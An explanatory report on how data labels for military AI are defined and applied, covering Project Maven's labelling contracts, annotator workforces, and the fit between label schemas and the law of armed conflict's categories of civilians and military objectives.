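# Data labelling for military AI: who defines the labels and how ambiguity reaches deployed systems

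## What a label is and how it reaches a military system

Armed forces use machine-learning systems to find vehicles and buildings in imagery, to estimate whether a person belongs to an armed group, and to assemble lists of possible targets. These systems depend on labels, which are categories attached to pieces of data, such as "truck" on part of an aerial image or "member of an armed group" on a person's record. Attaching labels is called annotation, and the people who do it are called annotators. Some are trained imagery analysts, and others are contract workers with no military background. The labels they attach and the definitions they work from largely determine what a system can later report to the officer who uses it.

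### Learning from labelled examples

Most of these systems are built with supervised learning, in which a computer model learns from examples that people have already sorted. Annotators might take a few thousand aerial images, draw a box round every vehicle and choose a category for it from a list. The model then predicts boxes and categories for the same images, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce any differences from the annotators' choices. After many passes, the model reproduces most of those choices, and engineers can run it on images that nobody has annotated. For each object it finds, it returns a box, a category and a score, usually between 0 and 1.

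The label schema is the list of categories and their definitions. Annotation guidelines are the written instructions for applying the schema, including to doubtful cases. Reference labels, often called "ground truth", are the labels that engineers treat as correct when they train or test a model. The threshold is the score above which a system reports a detection or flags a person. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator's screen shows a truck that scores 0.62 but not one that scores 0.41.

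Two public datasets from defence bodies show how labelling is done in practice. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of satellite images that the Pentagon's innovation unit built with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the American agency for imagery analysis. It holds about a million labelled objects in 60 categories. *COFGA* (Dahan, Diskin and colleagues, 2021) describes a smaller set that Israel's Ministry of Defense released in 2018, with 14,256 vehicles photographed from aircraft at much finer resolution. Neither is a targeting dataset, and armed forces seldom publish the schemas of systems they field. These two datasets are therefore evidence of how defence bodies label data, but they do not show what any particular weapon or targeting tool relies on.

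"Ground truth" is a misleading name for labels, because a model learns only from images and annotators' records of what they show. If annotators have marked five hundred farm trailers as trucks, a model that reports farm trailers as trucks has learned its task well, and a test against labels from the same annotators will not reveal the error. The COFGA schema is unusually explicit about annotators' judgement in its "perceived color" field, which Dahan and colleagues define as the colour a human analyst would use to describe the vehicle. The label "truck" also records a perception, though no schema defines it that way.

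A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the system is right eight times in ten. Dahan and colleagues point out that the measure used to rank entries in a public competition on the COFGA data considered only the order of a model's predictions, not their probabilities. A model could therefore do well on this measure even if its scores bore little relation to how often it was right.

### A pickup truck in seven steps

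A pickup truck parked beside a rural road with a tarpaulin over its load may be carrying animal feed, furniture or mortar rounds. This kind of doubt exists before any computer is involved. Gary Beckett, a retired F-15 pilot who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, recalls in *Targeting Tomorrow*, an article from the American defence-electronics association AFCEA, that when validating targets he found it hard to tell whether a person was shouldering a rocket launcher or a farming tool. Labelling turns such doubt into a recorded category through a series of decisions by different people.

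| Step | The decision | Who usually takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the system must find, and for what purpose | Military sponsor or programme office |
| Schema | Which categories exist and how they differ | Programme office, intelligence agency or developer |
| Guidelines | What to do with doubtful cases | The team that manages the dataset |
| Annotation | Which category this object gets | Annotators, then reviewers |
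| Training | Which labelled data the model learns from | The developer's engineers |
| Testing | Which reference labels and scores count as good enough | Developer and government testers |
| Use | Where to set the threshold and what to do with a detection | Commanders, their staff and operators |

A requirement to find vehicles covers any pickup truck, but if the requirement is to find vehicles that supply an armed group, someone has to translate it into visible features, because an overhead photograph rarely shows whom a vehicle supplies. Cook and Klawa (2025) write in *The Achilles' Heel of AI* that this often happens without people who know the mission, and that many datasets for national security and disaster response are built without subject experts or field operators. Annotators may then mark every vehicle on a road without recording whether each one is abandoned, mobile or structurally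 modified. Klawa works for a labelling company, and both draw on their own experience with American defence and intelligence projects, so their account is informed but is not a survey of the field.

An annotator can describe the truck only with the labels in the schema. In xView, "truck" is a parent category with eight subcategories, including "pickup truck", "utility truck" and "cargo truck". None of them describes what is under a tarpaulin. COFGA also has a pickup category, and it lets annotators tick additional features. Small vehicles, which include pickups, can be marked "open cargo area", but "soft shell box", the feature closest to a fabric cover, is available only for large vehicles. An annotator can therefore record the covered load only by leaving "open cargo area" unticked, and a later user of the data cannot tell whether the truck bed was covered or the annotator could not see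 it.

Annotators need guidelines because the truck looks small in the image. At xView's resolution of 0.3 metres per pixel, a pickup five and a half metres long covers about eighteen pixels by six or seven. Lam and colleagues told annotators to choose the specific category if they were confident and the parent category, "truck", if they were not, and to leave out any object less than about 20 per cent visible. Both rules are sensible, but they mean that the same pickup can be labelled "pickup truck", labelled "truck" or, if trees hide most of it, left out, depending on the annotator's confidence and the camera's angle.

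During annotation, someone has to choose a label for each object. The xView annotators worked at a single facility, one square kilometre at a time, and could message the dataset team with questions such as how a "facility" differs from a "building". Not every project has such a channel, and Cook and Klawa report that annotators who find a case ambiguous are more likely to skip it than to ask for a change in the schema. When annotators disagree, a rule or a person with authority decides which label to record, a step called adjudication. For COFGA, two teams of imagery analysts drew the boxes and sorted vehicles into small and large, and experts then corrected mistakes and resolved inconsistencies. Each vehicle ended up with exactly one subclass. The schema has no way to record "probably a pickup" or "the analysts differed", and the doubt about our truck is usually lost at this stage.

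Even after careful checking, reference labels can differ considerably from those experts would assign. xView's labels went through three rounds of review, the last of which compared them with experts' labels for sample areas. A batch passed if annotators had found at least 95 per cent of the objects the experts had labelled and at least 75 per cent of the annotators' boxes matched the experts' labels. Up to a quarter of the boxes in a passing sample could therefore have no match in the experts' labels.

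Training carries all of this into the model. Every pickup recorded as "truck" makes the model less likely to label other pickups "pickup truck". Engineers choose which images to use and how heavily to weight rare categories, but they work with the labels they receive. In 2018 the first models that Lam and colleagues trained on xView scored below 1 per cent on pickups, where 100 is perfect, although the data held more than a thousand examples. Detectors have improved greatly since, so the figure does not reflect current performance. But Lam and colleagues found that neither object size nor the number of examples explained the weakest categories, so doubtful labels may be one cause among several.

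Testers then run the model on images it has not seen and compare its outputs with reference labels that the same workforce made using the same schema and guidelines. Lam and colleagues, for instance, put roughly 60 per cent of xView's objects in the training set and 20 per cent in each of two test sets. If the annotators labelled the pickup a truck and the model does too, the test counts that as correct. Cook and Klawa warn that when the training and checking data contain the same systematic errors, the evaluation will be misleading.

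In use, the operator sees a box, the word "truck" and perhaps a score. The commander needs to know what the truck is doing and for whom, which none of the seven steps has determined. If the score falls below the threshold, the operator sees no box at all, which creates a different danger. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) distinguishes systems that mistake civilians for threats from systems that fail to detect civilians near a target. It gives the example of people in wheelchairs, whom a detector may miss because the training data included too few of them. Similarly, if a family's pickup is not shown on the screen, the family may be left out of the estimate of who is nearby.

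### Image detectors, scores for people, and target databases

Arguments about "military AI" often group together systems that have little in common. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Stop Saying "AI"* and sort the field by function into tools that process intelligence, tools that nominate targets, and autonomous weapons. They argue that criticism of one type does not always apply to another. For the study of labels, it is more useful to divide the field by what a label refers to and how anyone could check it.

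Image detectors, such as those of the Pentagon's Maven programme, label things that a camera can see. Whether an object is a pickup truck is a matter of fact that a better photograph or a soldier on the spot could settle. Labelling is difficult because of distance, image resolution and the choice of categories.

In systems that score people, a label such as "member of an armed group" is a conclusion about someone's role, which a photograph cannot settle. The people who train the system must first decide whom to treat as known members. The model then looks for characteristics that the chosen people share. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls these proxy features, as distinct from the legally determinative features that make someone a lawful target. A uniform is a proxy because soldiers are lawful targets for belonging to the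 enemy's forces, and the uniform is only good evidence that they do. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, systems rely on weaker proxies. Press accounts of Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100, mention frequent changes of phone and address, though the factual basis of those accounts is disputed. Bruun and Bo give prepaid phone cards as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. A designer may take them as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers use them every day.

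A target database doesn't need a model. It is the official record of sites and their functions, from which staff draw target lists and no-strike lists. Each entry is a label, such as one identifying the building at given coordinates as a naval facility. An annotator's error on one image may have little effect on a model trained on thousands of examples, but an error in a database entry can go straight to the people planning a strike. An entry can also be right when someone writes it and wrong years later, a possibility that drew wide attention after the strike at Minab, in Iran. Even a sound definition doesn't help if it is applied to the wrong building. Wolf notes that NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because the attackers mistook it for a different building, not because anyone had judged an embassy to be a lawful target.

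One system may combine all of these, with a detector's output going into a person's file or a new database entry. Bruun and Bo observe that a misidentification causes harm directly in an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets itself, but in a decision-support system it causes harm only if a person acts on the recommendation.

### Why definitions are a matter of governance

Some labels contain a legal judgement, so it matters who had the authority to make that judgement as well as whether the label is correct. Much of the above could be treated as quality control, which means finding and correcting wrong labels. That would be enough if every label had a right answer that better work would uncover.

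Under the law of armed conflict, an object is a military objective, and so open to attack, if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A pickup truck is ordinarily a civilian object but can become a military objective through its use, for example if it carries ammunition to fighters. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the UN Secretary-General in 2025 that people must make these legal determinations and that the users of a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

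Suppose a schema contains the category "military vehicle", and its guidelines require annotators to apply it to covered pickups travelling in convoy. The rule may have been reasonable for the region the training images came from. But a system trained on these labels tends to show the operator every covered pickup in a convoy as a military vehicle, even in places and months that whoever wrote the rule never considered. In Wolf's terms, the cover and the convoy are proxies for the ammunition, and they were judged good enough by someone on the dataset team who neither planned nor decided upon an attack.

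Commanders have long been able to declare a whole group hostile in advance, after which soldiers may attack its members once they have positively identified them. Wolf accepts this practice and focuses on the decisions that follow it, which are how to sort people or objects into the class, which features to use, and what level of probability is enough. A stricter standard spares more civilians but lets more real targets go, so someone has to decide how to balance the two. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers all these stages, because a mistake at any of them can lead to an attack on civilians. He bases this on the purpose of the rule, since legal commentary has mostly discussed the duty as it applies to whether an individual object qualifies as a target.

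Israel has responded to such concerns by saying that, in the wider targeting process, people verify each target just as they would if no such system existed. How reassuring this is depends on what information the reviewer has. Wolf describes two ways a person can catch a false classification. One is to bring in information the system did not use, such as fresh surveillance of the truck being unloaded. The other is to check whether the result seems plausible given the system's own data. For the covered pickup, a plausibility check means looking at the same tarpaulin from the same angle, already labelled "military vehicle".

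## Who writes the definitions and who applies them

Much of what is publicly known about who labels military data comes from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in surveillance imagery. Three parts of the US Department of Defense have run all or some of it since 2017. Crowd workers, contractors with security clearances and military analysts have reportedly labelled images for it. Official documents list the offices, suppliers and prices, but contain far less about who decides what a category means. The request for bids on the current labelling contract might show who decides, but it is on a classified website.

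### Maven's first list

Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, created Maven on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team began with six people, with Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan as director and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor leading the work. It belonged to the office of the undersecretary of defense for intelligence, whose analysts had millions of hours of video to review. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

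In July 2017 Cukor told a technology conference that the immediate focus was on 38 classes of objects, according to the Department of Defense's account of his speech, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He described them as the kinds of things the department needed to detect, especially in the fight against Islamic State. The account doesn't list or define the classes, or identify who chose them.

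A label schema reflects the questions its writers wanted to answer. Analysts following an insurgent group need to tell one civilian-looking vehicle from another, while analysts following a regular army care more about types of tank and launcher. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said in 2024 that the number of Maven models had risen significantly since his agency took over the programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. Adding models does not necessarily improve the definitions, though, if categories written for Iraq and Syria are carried over without review.

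Cukor also called the work of sorting and labelling data "inherently governmental", an American procurement term for tasks so closely tied to public authority that officials must do them. He said a large group of analysts and engineers was cleaning the data, and a labelling company would provide services on the department's classified and unclassified networks so that "our workforce" could label it. On this description, government staff rather than the company would decide how to label the data.

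Seven years later, in July 2024, the NGA gave Scale AI, a San Francisco company, a one-year, $24 million contract to provide "high-quality data labels" for Maven, according to the agency's *Contract Announcements*. The NGA may still have written every definition, but it had now hired a contractor for some of the work that Cukor had reserved for government staff.

### Who owns Maven now

"Maven" refers to both a family of computer-vision models that find and classify objects in imagery and the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir. The platform shows the models' detections on a map with other intelligence and lets staff plan strikes from the same screen.

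Different offices have been responsible for Maven's platform and its computer-vision models for several years. In 2022 the Pentagon began dividing Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which is responsible for spreading AI across the department. That October, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that a late federal budget was holding up the CDAO's share of the move. Once Maven was divided, the CDAO paid for the platform's licences and ran its text functions, while the NGA produced the computer-vision models, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. On 7 November 2023 the NGA's part became a "program of record", which gives it a settled place in the defence budget, as *Project Maven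 Transitions to Program of Record* (Defense Daily, 2023) reported.

In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the NGA to transfer the platform's administration, oversight and support to the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported that he wanted the platform to become its own program of record by the end of September and ordered all its contracts to move to an existing Army agreement. In September Cameron Stanley, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, publicly described new uses for the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. His remarks are consistent with the transfer having gone ahead, but he spoke before the deadline, so they do not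 confirm that the Pentagon met it.

The models and their labels appear to have stayed with NGA. Katrina Manson, a journalist who interviewed Maven's staff and opponents for a book on the programme, told DefenseScoop that, as the memo was written, nothing would in theory change for NGA's own Maven, though she intended to check. The Pentagon declined to comment. On 28 May NGA (2026) invited companies to hear about Grand Canyon, a planned contract for developing, testing and fielding machine-learning models. NGA would be unlikely to plan such a purchase if it expected to lose its models soon.

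If this reading is right, an officer who keeps seeing farm trailers marked as trucks is using the CDAO's platform, but only the NGA can correct the model or the definition behind it. Feinberg wrote that the new status would "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". Those lines run through the platform's programme office, but none of the public descriptions of the transfer identifies who must pass complaints about labels from that office to the agency that pays for the labelling.

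### The Sequoia contract

Labelling for the NGA's models is now done mainly under a contract called Sequoia. When NGA (2024) invited bids, it described Sequoia as its largest data labelling effort to date, with a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years. The contract lasts three years, with a single option to extend it by four, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*. Sequoia is an "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity" contract, so the agency places orders as it needs them and may spend much less than the ceiling.

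Spread evenly, the full sum would be about $101 million a year, roughly four times the value of Scale AI's one-year contract. Sequoia also has a wider scope, serving several NGA programmes, the rest of the Defense Department and other users of geospatial intelligence, and covering language processing and office automation as well as imagery.

The agency planned from the start to choose a single supplier through open competition, according to Intelligence Community News' *NGA moves ahead with SEQUOIA*. On 25 September 2025 it chose Enabled Intelligence, a Falls Church, Virginia, company founded in 2020 that specialises in labelling classified data. The company beat its larger rival Scale AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025). Its partners include BAE Systems, the satellite company Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence) and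 Whiteboard Federal. The contract is meant to help AI systems tell objects apart, for example by picking out targets of interest in satellite images, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. Much of the work will be done by hand, through what Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort* describes as "manual inputs".

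Outsiders had only a brief chance to see the terms. In March 2024 the NGA posted a draft request for proposals on an unclassified website for contractors, according to Intelligence Community News' *NGA posts AI/ML Data Labeling draft RFP* (2024). It invited comments, particularly on the pricing structure, the criteria for judging bids and the performance work statement, which sets out what the supplier must do. The deadline was 29 March, later extended to 5 April. By the end of May the agency had put its answers to questions from interested parties on a classified site, according to the notices collected in HigherGov's *SEQUOIA (Formerly known as AI/ML Data Labeling)* (2024). Later HigherGov notices show that the final request, its first amendment and a further set of answers went to the same site that autumn.

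The NGA's announcements and these notices contain no terms on who writes the schema, who may approve changes to it, how the agency accepts or rejects finished work, or who owns the labels. Secrecy about the images is understandable, but without these terms an outsider cannot tell whether an annotator who finds a category unworkable can get it changed within a week or must wait for a contract amendment. Nor can an outsider tell whether the NGA could give the labels and guidelines to a different company or an independent auditor if it doubted them.

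The pricing makes the acceptance test especially important. The NGA lists Sequoia as a firm fixed price contract, which pays the supplier an agreed sum regardless of its costs. If that sum depends on the number of labels delivered, every minute an annotator spends on a doubtful tarpaulin reduces the company's margin, and only a demanding test gives the company a commercial reason to take that time. Sequoia's acceptance standard could be much stricter or looser than the one xView's batches had to meet.

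Using a single supplier can also hide unclear definitions. One company can train all its annotators on the same guidelines, which makes their labels more consistent, but annotators with shared habits may agree about a poor definition for years. If two companies label the same images and keep disagreeing about one category, that shows the definition is unclear. The NGA can compensate for having one supplier by asking its own analysts to label some of the images independently, but the public notices don't mention whether it does.

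Enabled Intelligence is also Maxar's model validation partner on an NGA contract, won in June 2025, to deliver automatic detections of aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars (Taylor, 2025, *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*). The company therefore supplies the agency with training labels and helps check detections that the agency buys from Maxar. Few companies have staff cleared for such work, so some overlap is hard to avoid, and the two jobs may involve different people and data. But if both jobs use the same guidelines, a mistaken definition in the training labels could go unnoticed in validation.

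### Crowd workers, cleared contractors and military analysts

What annotators know and can see depends largely on who employs them. In 2019 The Intercept reported that Google, an early Maven partner, had obtained labels for the project through Figure Eight, a company that splits large jobs into small online tasks for paid crowd workers. Google had withdrawn from Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. The crowd workers reportedly did not know what their labels were for, so they could neither object to the project nor use its purpose to decide doubtful cases. For example, someone told only to mark vehicles has no reason to wonder whether covered and open pickups belong in the same category.

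Contractors can label classified images if the government has investigated their backgrounds and cleared them to see secret material, but an open crowd cannot. Poulson reported in *The next year of AI target analysis* that Scale AI opened a labelling office in St. Louis, Missouri, and has called it an "ammo factory" for the "AI wars". Given that nickname, the people who work there almost certainly know that their work has a military use, but that doesn't tell them what a commander will do with a detection.

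Even people with clearances see only what their level and task allow. Trey Treadwell, an NGA official, explained at an event that Poulson attended in January 2025 that Maven's original system ran on a network for secret material, while the NGA works mainly on a separate network for top secret material. An annotator on the secret network could label a truck outside a warehouse without access to a top secret report on what the warehouse holds.

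Peter Kant, the chief executive of Enabled Intelligence, said when the company won Sequoia that his "rigorously trained and skilled workforce" would provide "precise, unbiased data labeling". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and the claim would be hard to test without seeing its guidelines. Even if it is true, good training only makes annotators apply a definition faithfully, whether or not the definition is a good one.

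Military analysts usually know the most. They may have followed the same road for months and can compare the image with intercepted communications or earlier reports. Whitworth said that he relied on veterans of ten to forty years to notice when an adversary was confounding the training data and to have the model recalibrated. But analysts' time is scarce, which was the reason for Maven. The NGA now tries to collect labels from work analysts already do. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that computer vision goes over an image first and an analyst then works out "what it means". The agency structures these observations and feeds them back into its AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*.

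Analysts' knowledge can also cause problems when it goes beyond what the image shows. For example, an analyst might learn from an intercepted call that a covered pickup is carrying mortar rounds and record it as a military vehicle. The analyst is right, but the model receives only the image and the label, so it will tend to connect the label with the tarpaulin, the road or the time of day. A crowd worker who labelled the same image "pickup truck" would have known much less but given the model a safer example. Expert labels are most useful if the record also shows whether the expert relied on the image alone.

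### Labelling outside the United States

Israel's Ministry of Defense published the COFGA dataset's categories along with its images. Researchers anywhere can therefore dispute the dataset's definition of a pickup, but not the definitions used in Israel's operational systems.

Definitions can also pass from one country's armed forces to another's. Some NATO allies use the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS. If the detections they see come from the NGA's models, those allies are working with American categories, whatever their own doctrine or legal advisers would have chosen. CSIS does not explain which models the allies receive or whether they can change the labels. Ukraine shares annotated battlefield data with its partners, which could move definitions in the opposite direction. A country that trains a detector on this data adopts Ukrainian annotators' decisions about what to mark and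 what to ignore, and those decisions suit a war in which both armies use much of the same Soviet-designed equipment.

### Who takes part in writing definitions

Official and press accounts of Maven's labelling mention intelligence officers, imagery analysts, engineers and suppliers. The NGA sought outside comments on the draft of what became Sequoia from companies that might bid. Lawyers, field operators, regional specialists and people who live in the filmed areas don't appear in these accounts. This is weak evidence that they weren't involved, because press releases seldom list everyone at a meeting and an agency of the NGA's size has its own lawyers and regional experts. Their absence from the accounts is, however, consistent with what Cook and Klawa report from their own projects.

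Whitworth's own remarks can be used to argue for involving lawyers. In August 2024 he told reporters that analysts using these systems face "this issue of distinction", meaning telling combatant from non-combatant and enemy from non-enemy, and called it one of the hardest things in targeting, MeriTalk reported. Distinction is a principle of the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from lawful targets. At the same event Whitworth presented a pilot scheme for accrediting AI models, meant to ensure that everyone has the same standards on distinction, accuracy, precision and "locational error".

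Distinction does not fit easily into that list. Engineers can measure locational error by comparing a model's coordinates with surveyed ones. To measure distinction the same way, they would need reference labels identifying combatants, and somebody would have to make that legal judgement for each example. The NGA describes the Maven models' work more modestly, as detecting, tracking and classifying objects and finding patterns. A lawyer reviewing the schema could insist that its categories stay within those limits, so that annotators record a "truck with covered load" and someone who knows what the truck is carrying decides whether to call it "military".

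Leaving out other people would lead to different mistakes. Gary Beckett, the pilot who found it hard to tell a rocket launcher from a farming tool on a person's shoulder, could have warned the people writing a schema that two of their categories look alike from the air. A specialist in the region might know that trucks there travel in groups, under tarpaulins, at harvest time. Local people know such things best, and they are also the people a false detection endangers. Any migrant worker could have corrected the designer in Bruun and Bo's example of the prepaid phones.

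### The case for central control

One serious reason to have a small technical team control the definitions is consistency. If every command defines "truck" for itself, nobody can combine the datasets or compare two models fairly. Treadwell said the NGA intended to share labelling with the Army, the Navy, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, and he called it a "fool's errand" not to. Sharing saves money and provides enough examples of rare objects to train models.

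Secrecy applies to the labelling guidelines as much as to the images. An adversary who knew that a deployed detector was trained under a labelling rule like xView's, which left out mostly hidden objects, would know roughly how much of a launcher to cover. Even a list of categories would let the adversary work out which of its weapons the detector was not trained to find.

Wider review would also have slowed the project. Cukor's team planned to have algorithms in the field by the end of 2017, about eight months after Work's memo, and could not have kept to that schedule if lawyers, several commands and a panel of regional specialists had each had to approve 38 definitions. During the delay, analysts would have kept missing things in video that nobody had time to watch, and some of what they missed could have threatened civilians as well as soldiers.

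Consistency makes a good definition more useful, but if five agencies share a badly drawn category, all five make the same mistake, and their agreement may look like confirmation. The agencies also have different purposes. An analyst estimating the size of an army can tolerate some mislabelled trucks, because false detections and missed trucks partly cancel out in the total. Someone choosing a target can't tolerate such errors, because each one involves a specific vehicle and the people in it. A shared dataset would need to record the purpose each definition was written for.

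The argument from speed is strongest for a first version. Discussing a definition before annotation starts takes a few hours. Correcting it after annotators have applied it to a hundred thousand images may mean rechecking them all, so a short early review can save time. The reviewers also needn't approve all 38 classes. A team could send them only the categories that depend on function, allegiance or intent, and leave out classes such as "railcar" that are unlikely to raise legal questions.

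Secrecy justifies keeping a schema from the public, but military lawyers, pilots and the NGA's own regional analysts already hold clearances and could read it. Only the people who live in the area of operations have to be excluded. Their knowledge can still reach the annotators through specialists who have lived there, aid organisations, or investigations of earlier strikes that hit the wrong vehicle. This requires a named person who is responsible for collecting this knowledge and has the authority to change a definition in response.

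## What a list of classes can and cannot express

The classes in military data record four kinds of fact, and each kind needs different evidence. Anyone reviewing a label schema therefore needs to know which kind each class records.

| Kind of label | Examples | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | "truck", "person lying down" | An image clear enough to show the shape |
| Type | "T-72", "container ship" | A sharper image, and an annotator who knows the distinguishing features |
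| Function | "command post", "ammunition truck" | Observation over time, intercepted communications or reports from the spot |
| Legal status or intent | "combatant", "military objective", "threat" | Facts about conduct, organisation and use, and a legal rule to apply to them |

An image can show an object's appearance and type because the evidence for both is its shape. A T-72, a Soviet-designed tank about seven metres long without its gun, covers roughly 23 pixels by 12 at xView's resolution. An annotator can probably tell it from a truck but not from other tanks. A closer photograph would show which model it is, but might not show whose it is, since Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72. The object could also be an inflatable decoy, which the law allows armies to use and which, if well made, has the same outline as the tank.

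Function is harder to see. A command post may be in the basement of an ordinary house, and analysts usually infer its purpose from couriers, radio traffic and guards rather than from the building's appearance. Sometimes an image is enough, as when video shows a crew firing a mortar. More often the image fits several functions, and the annotator must use other information or guess.

Legal status is a conclusion reached by applying a rule to facts. Two analysts can agree about everything in a video and still disagree about whether the man in it is a lawful target, because they interpret the rule differently. "Threat" is even vaguer, because it mixes what a person can do with what he intends to do.

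Text and facial images have similar limits. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform whose vision models detect vehicles and structures while its language models search text for information about hostile actors and their intent. A message may reveal what its writer intends, but the writer may also be boasting or repeating a rumour. Facial recognition can supply a name, but Andersin (2025) explains in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that the software returns only a probability that two images show the same face. Even a perfect match establishes only identity, and whether the person is a lawful target depends on why somebody put the name on a list.

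### The legal categories

Article 50 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* defines civilians by exclusion, as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few related groups, such as organised resistance movements and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Article 43 defines the armed forces as all organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to a party to the conflict. Their members are combatants, except for medical personnel and chaplains.

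Article 52 defines civilian objects in the same way, as all objects that are not military objectives. Its two tests for a military objective both depend on context. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank usually passes the first test by its nature, while a pickup truck passes it only because of how someone uses it or plans to use it.

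These definitions fit badly with supervised learning, because civilians share no feature except that they fall outside the other groups. A developer who adds a "civilian" class therefore has to choose examples, and the model learns to recognise people who resemble them. It may then fail to recognise a civilian in a camouflage jacket, although the jacket does not change his legal status.

If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires the parties to treat that person as one. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects. In case of doubt, the parties must presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, houses and schools, are not being used to contribute effectively to military action.

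Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective and that it has no special protection. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that either condition is not met. A label that was right during planning may therefore no longer justify the attack when the aircraft arrives.

### Who is bound, and where the US Manual differs

By 2023, 174 states had joined the Protocol, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it.

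The ICRC's study of customary law includes some of the same definitions. Rule 9 defines civilian objects as the Protocol does, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected objects and property*. Rule 47 covers attacks on people who are out of the fight, as Every Casualty Counts' *Victim status* notes. The Protocol's main definitions apply to wars between states. For conflicts involving armed groups, the ICRC's *Civilian person* defines civilians as everyone who belongs to neither a state's armed forces nor an organised armed group.

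Whether the rules of doubt are also customary law has been disputed. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) describes the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual as authoritative guidance for the department's personnel. From 2015, the Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. It warned that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and that fighters might exploit it by hiding among civilians.

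In July 2023 the department reversed this position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Michael Meier, a civilian adviser to the Army's senior lawyer, wrote in the same Lieber Institute series that the new text described what American forces already did. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called the change a mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters.

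The new American wording is stricter than the Protocol's in one respect, because it makes the presumption the starting point of every assessment. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, whose analysis is discussed in another Lieber Institute commentary, point out that the Protocol's presumption applies only when there is doubt, and that Britain reads this as substantial doubt. But the Manual sets no fixed standard of proof, and some doubt does not rule out an attack if the commander judges in good faith. Older guidance may still be in circulation. Lawfare quotes an Army legal deskbook that does not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law, citing a paragraph number from the Manual's 2015 edition.

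People who write schemas may affect whether the presumption is overcome, because the Manual lets decision-makers rely on information from other people or other means without having seen the target themselves. A detection labelled "military vehicle" could therefore count as information that a truck is a military objective. If the image and the model's skill were the same but the label were "truck with covered load", the detection would add little, and the presumption would stand until somebody learned more.

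### "Military-age male"

The class name "military-age male" describes a person's sex and age, but the word "military" also suggests a role. An annotator watching drone video has to guess sex and age from height, clothing and gait, so a tall fifteen-year-old may end up in the class. Even if every guess is right, the class includes most of the men in any town.

Under the 2023 Manual, age and gender may be relevant, but being a "military-aged male", with no further information, is "speculative and insufficient" to make someone a military objective. The Manual does not forbid including the class in a dataset, and an analyst could reasonably combine it with evidence of what the man is doing.

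What a label suggests also depends on the other classes in the schema. If annotators can choose only "military-age male", "woman" or "child", they cannot record a man without suggesting a military connection, and a count of "military-age males" near a building may look like a count of possible fighters. The label "adult, apparently male" would record the same observation without suggesting a role.

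### Direct participation in hostilities

Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties do not define direct participation. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, proposes three criteria, all of which an act must meet to qualify.

1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that have protection against direct attack.
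2. **Direct causation.** There is a direct causal link between the harm and the act itself, or between the harm and a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The act is specifically designed to cause this harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

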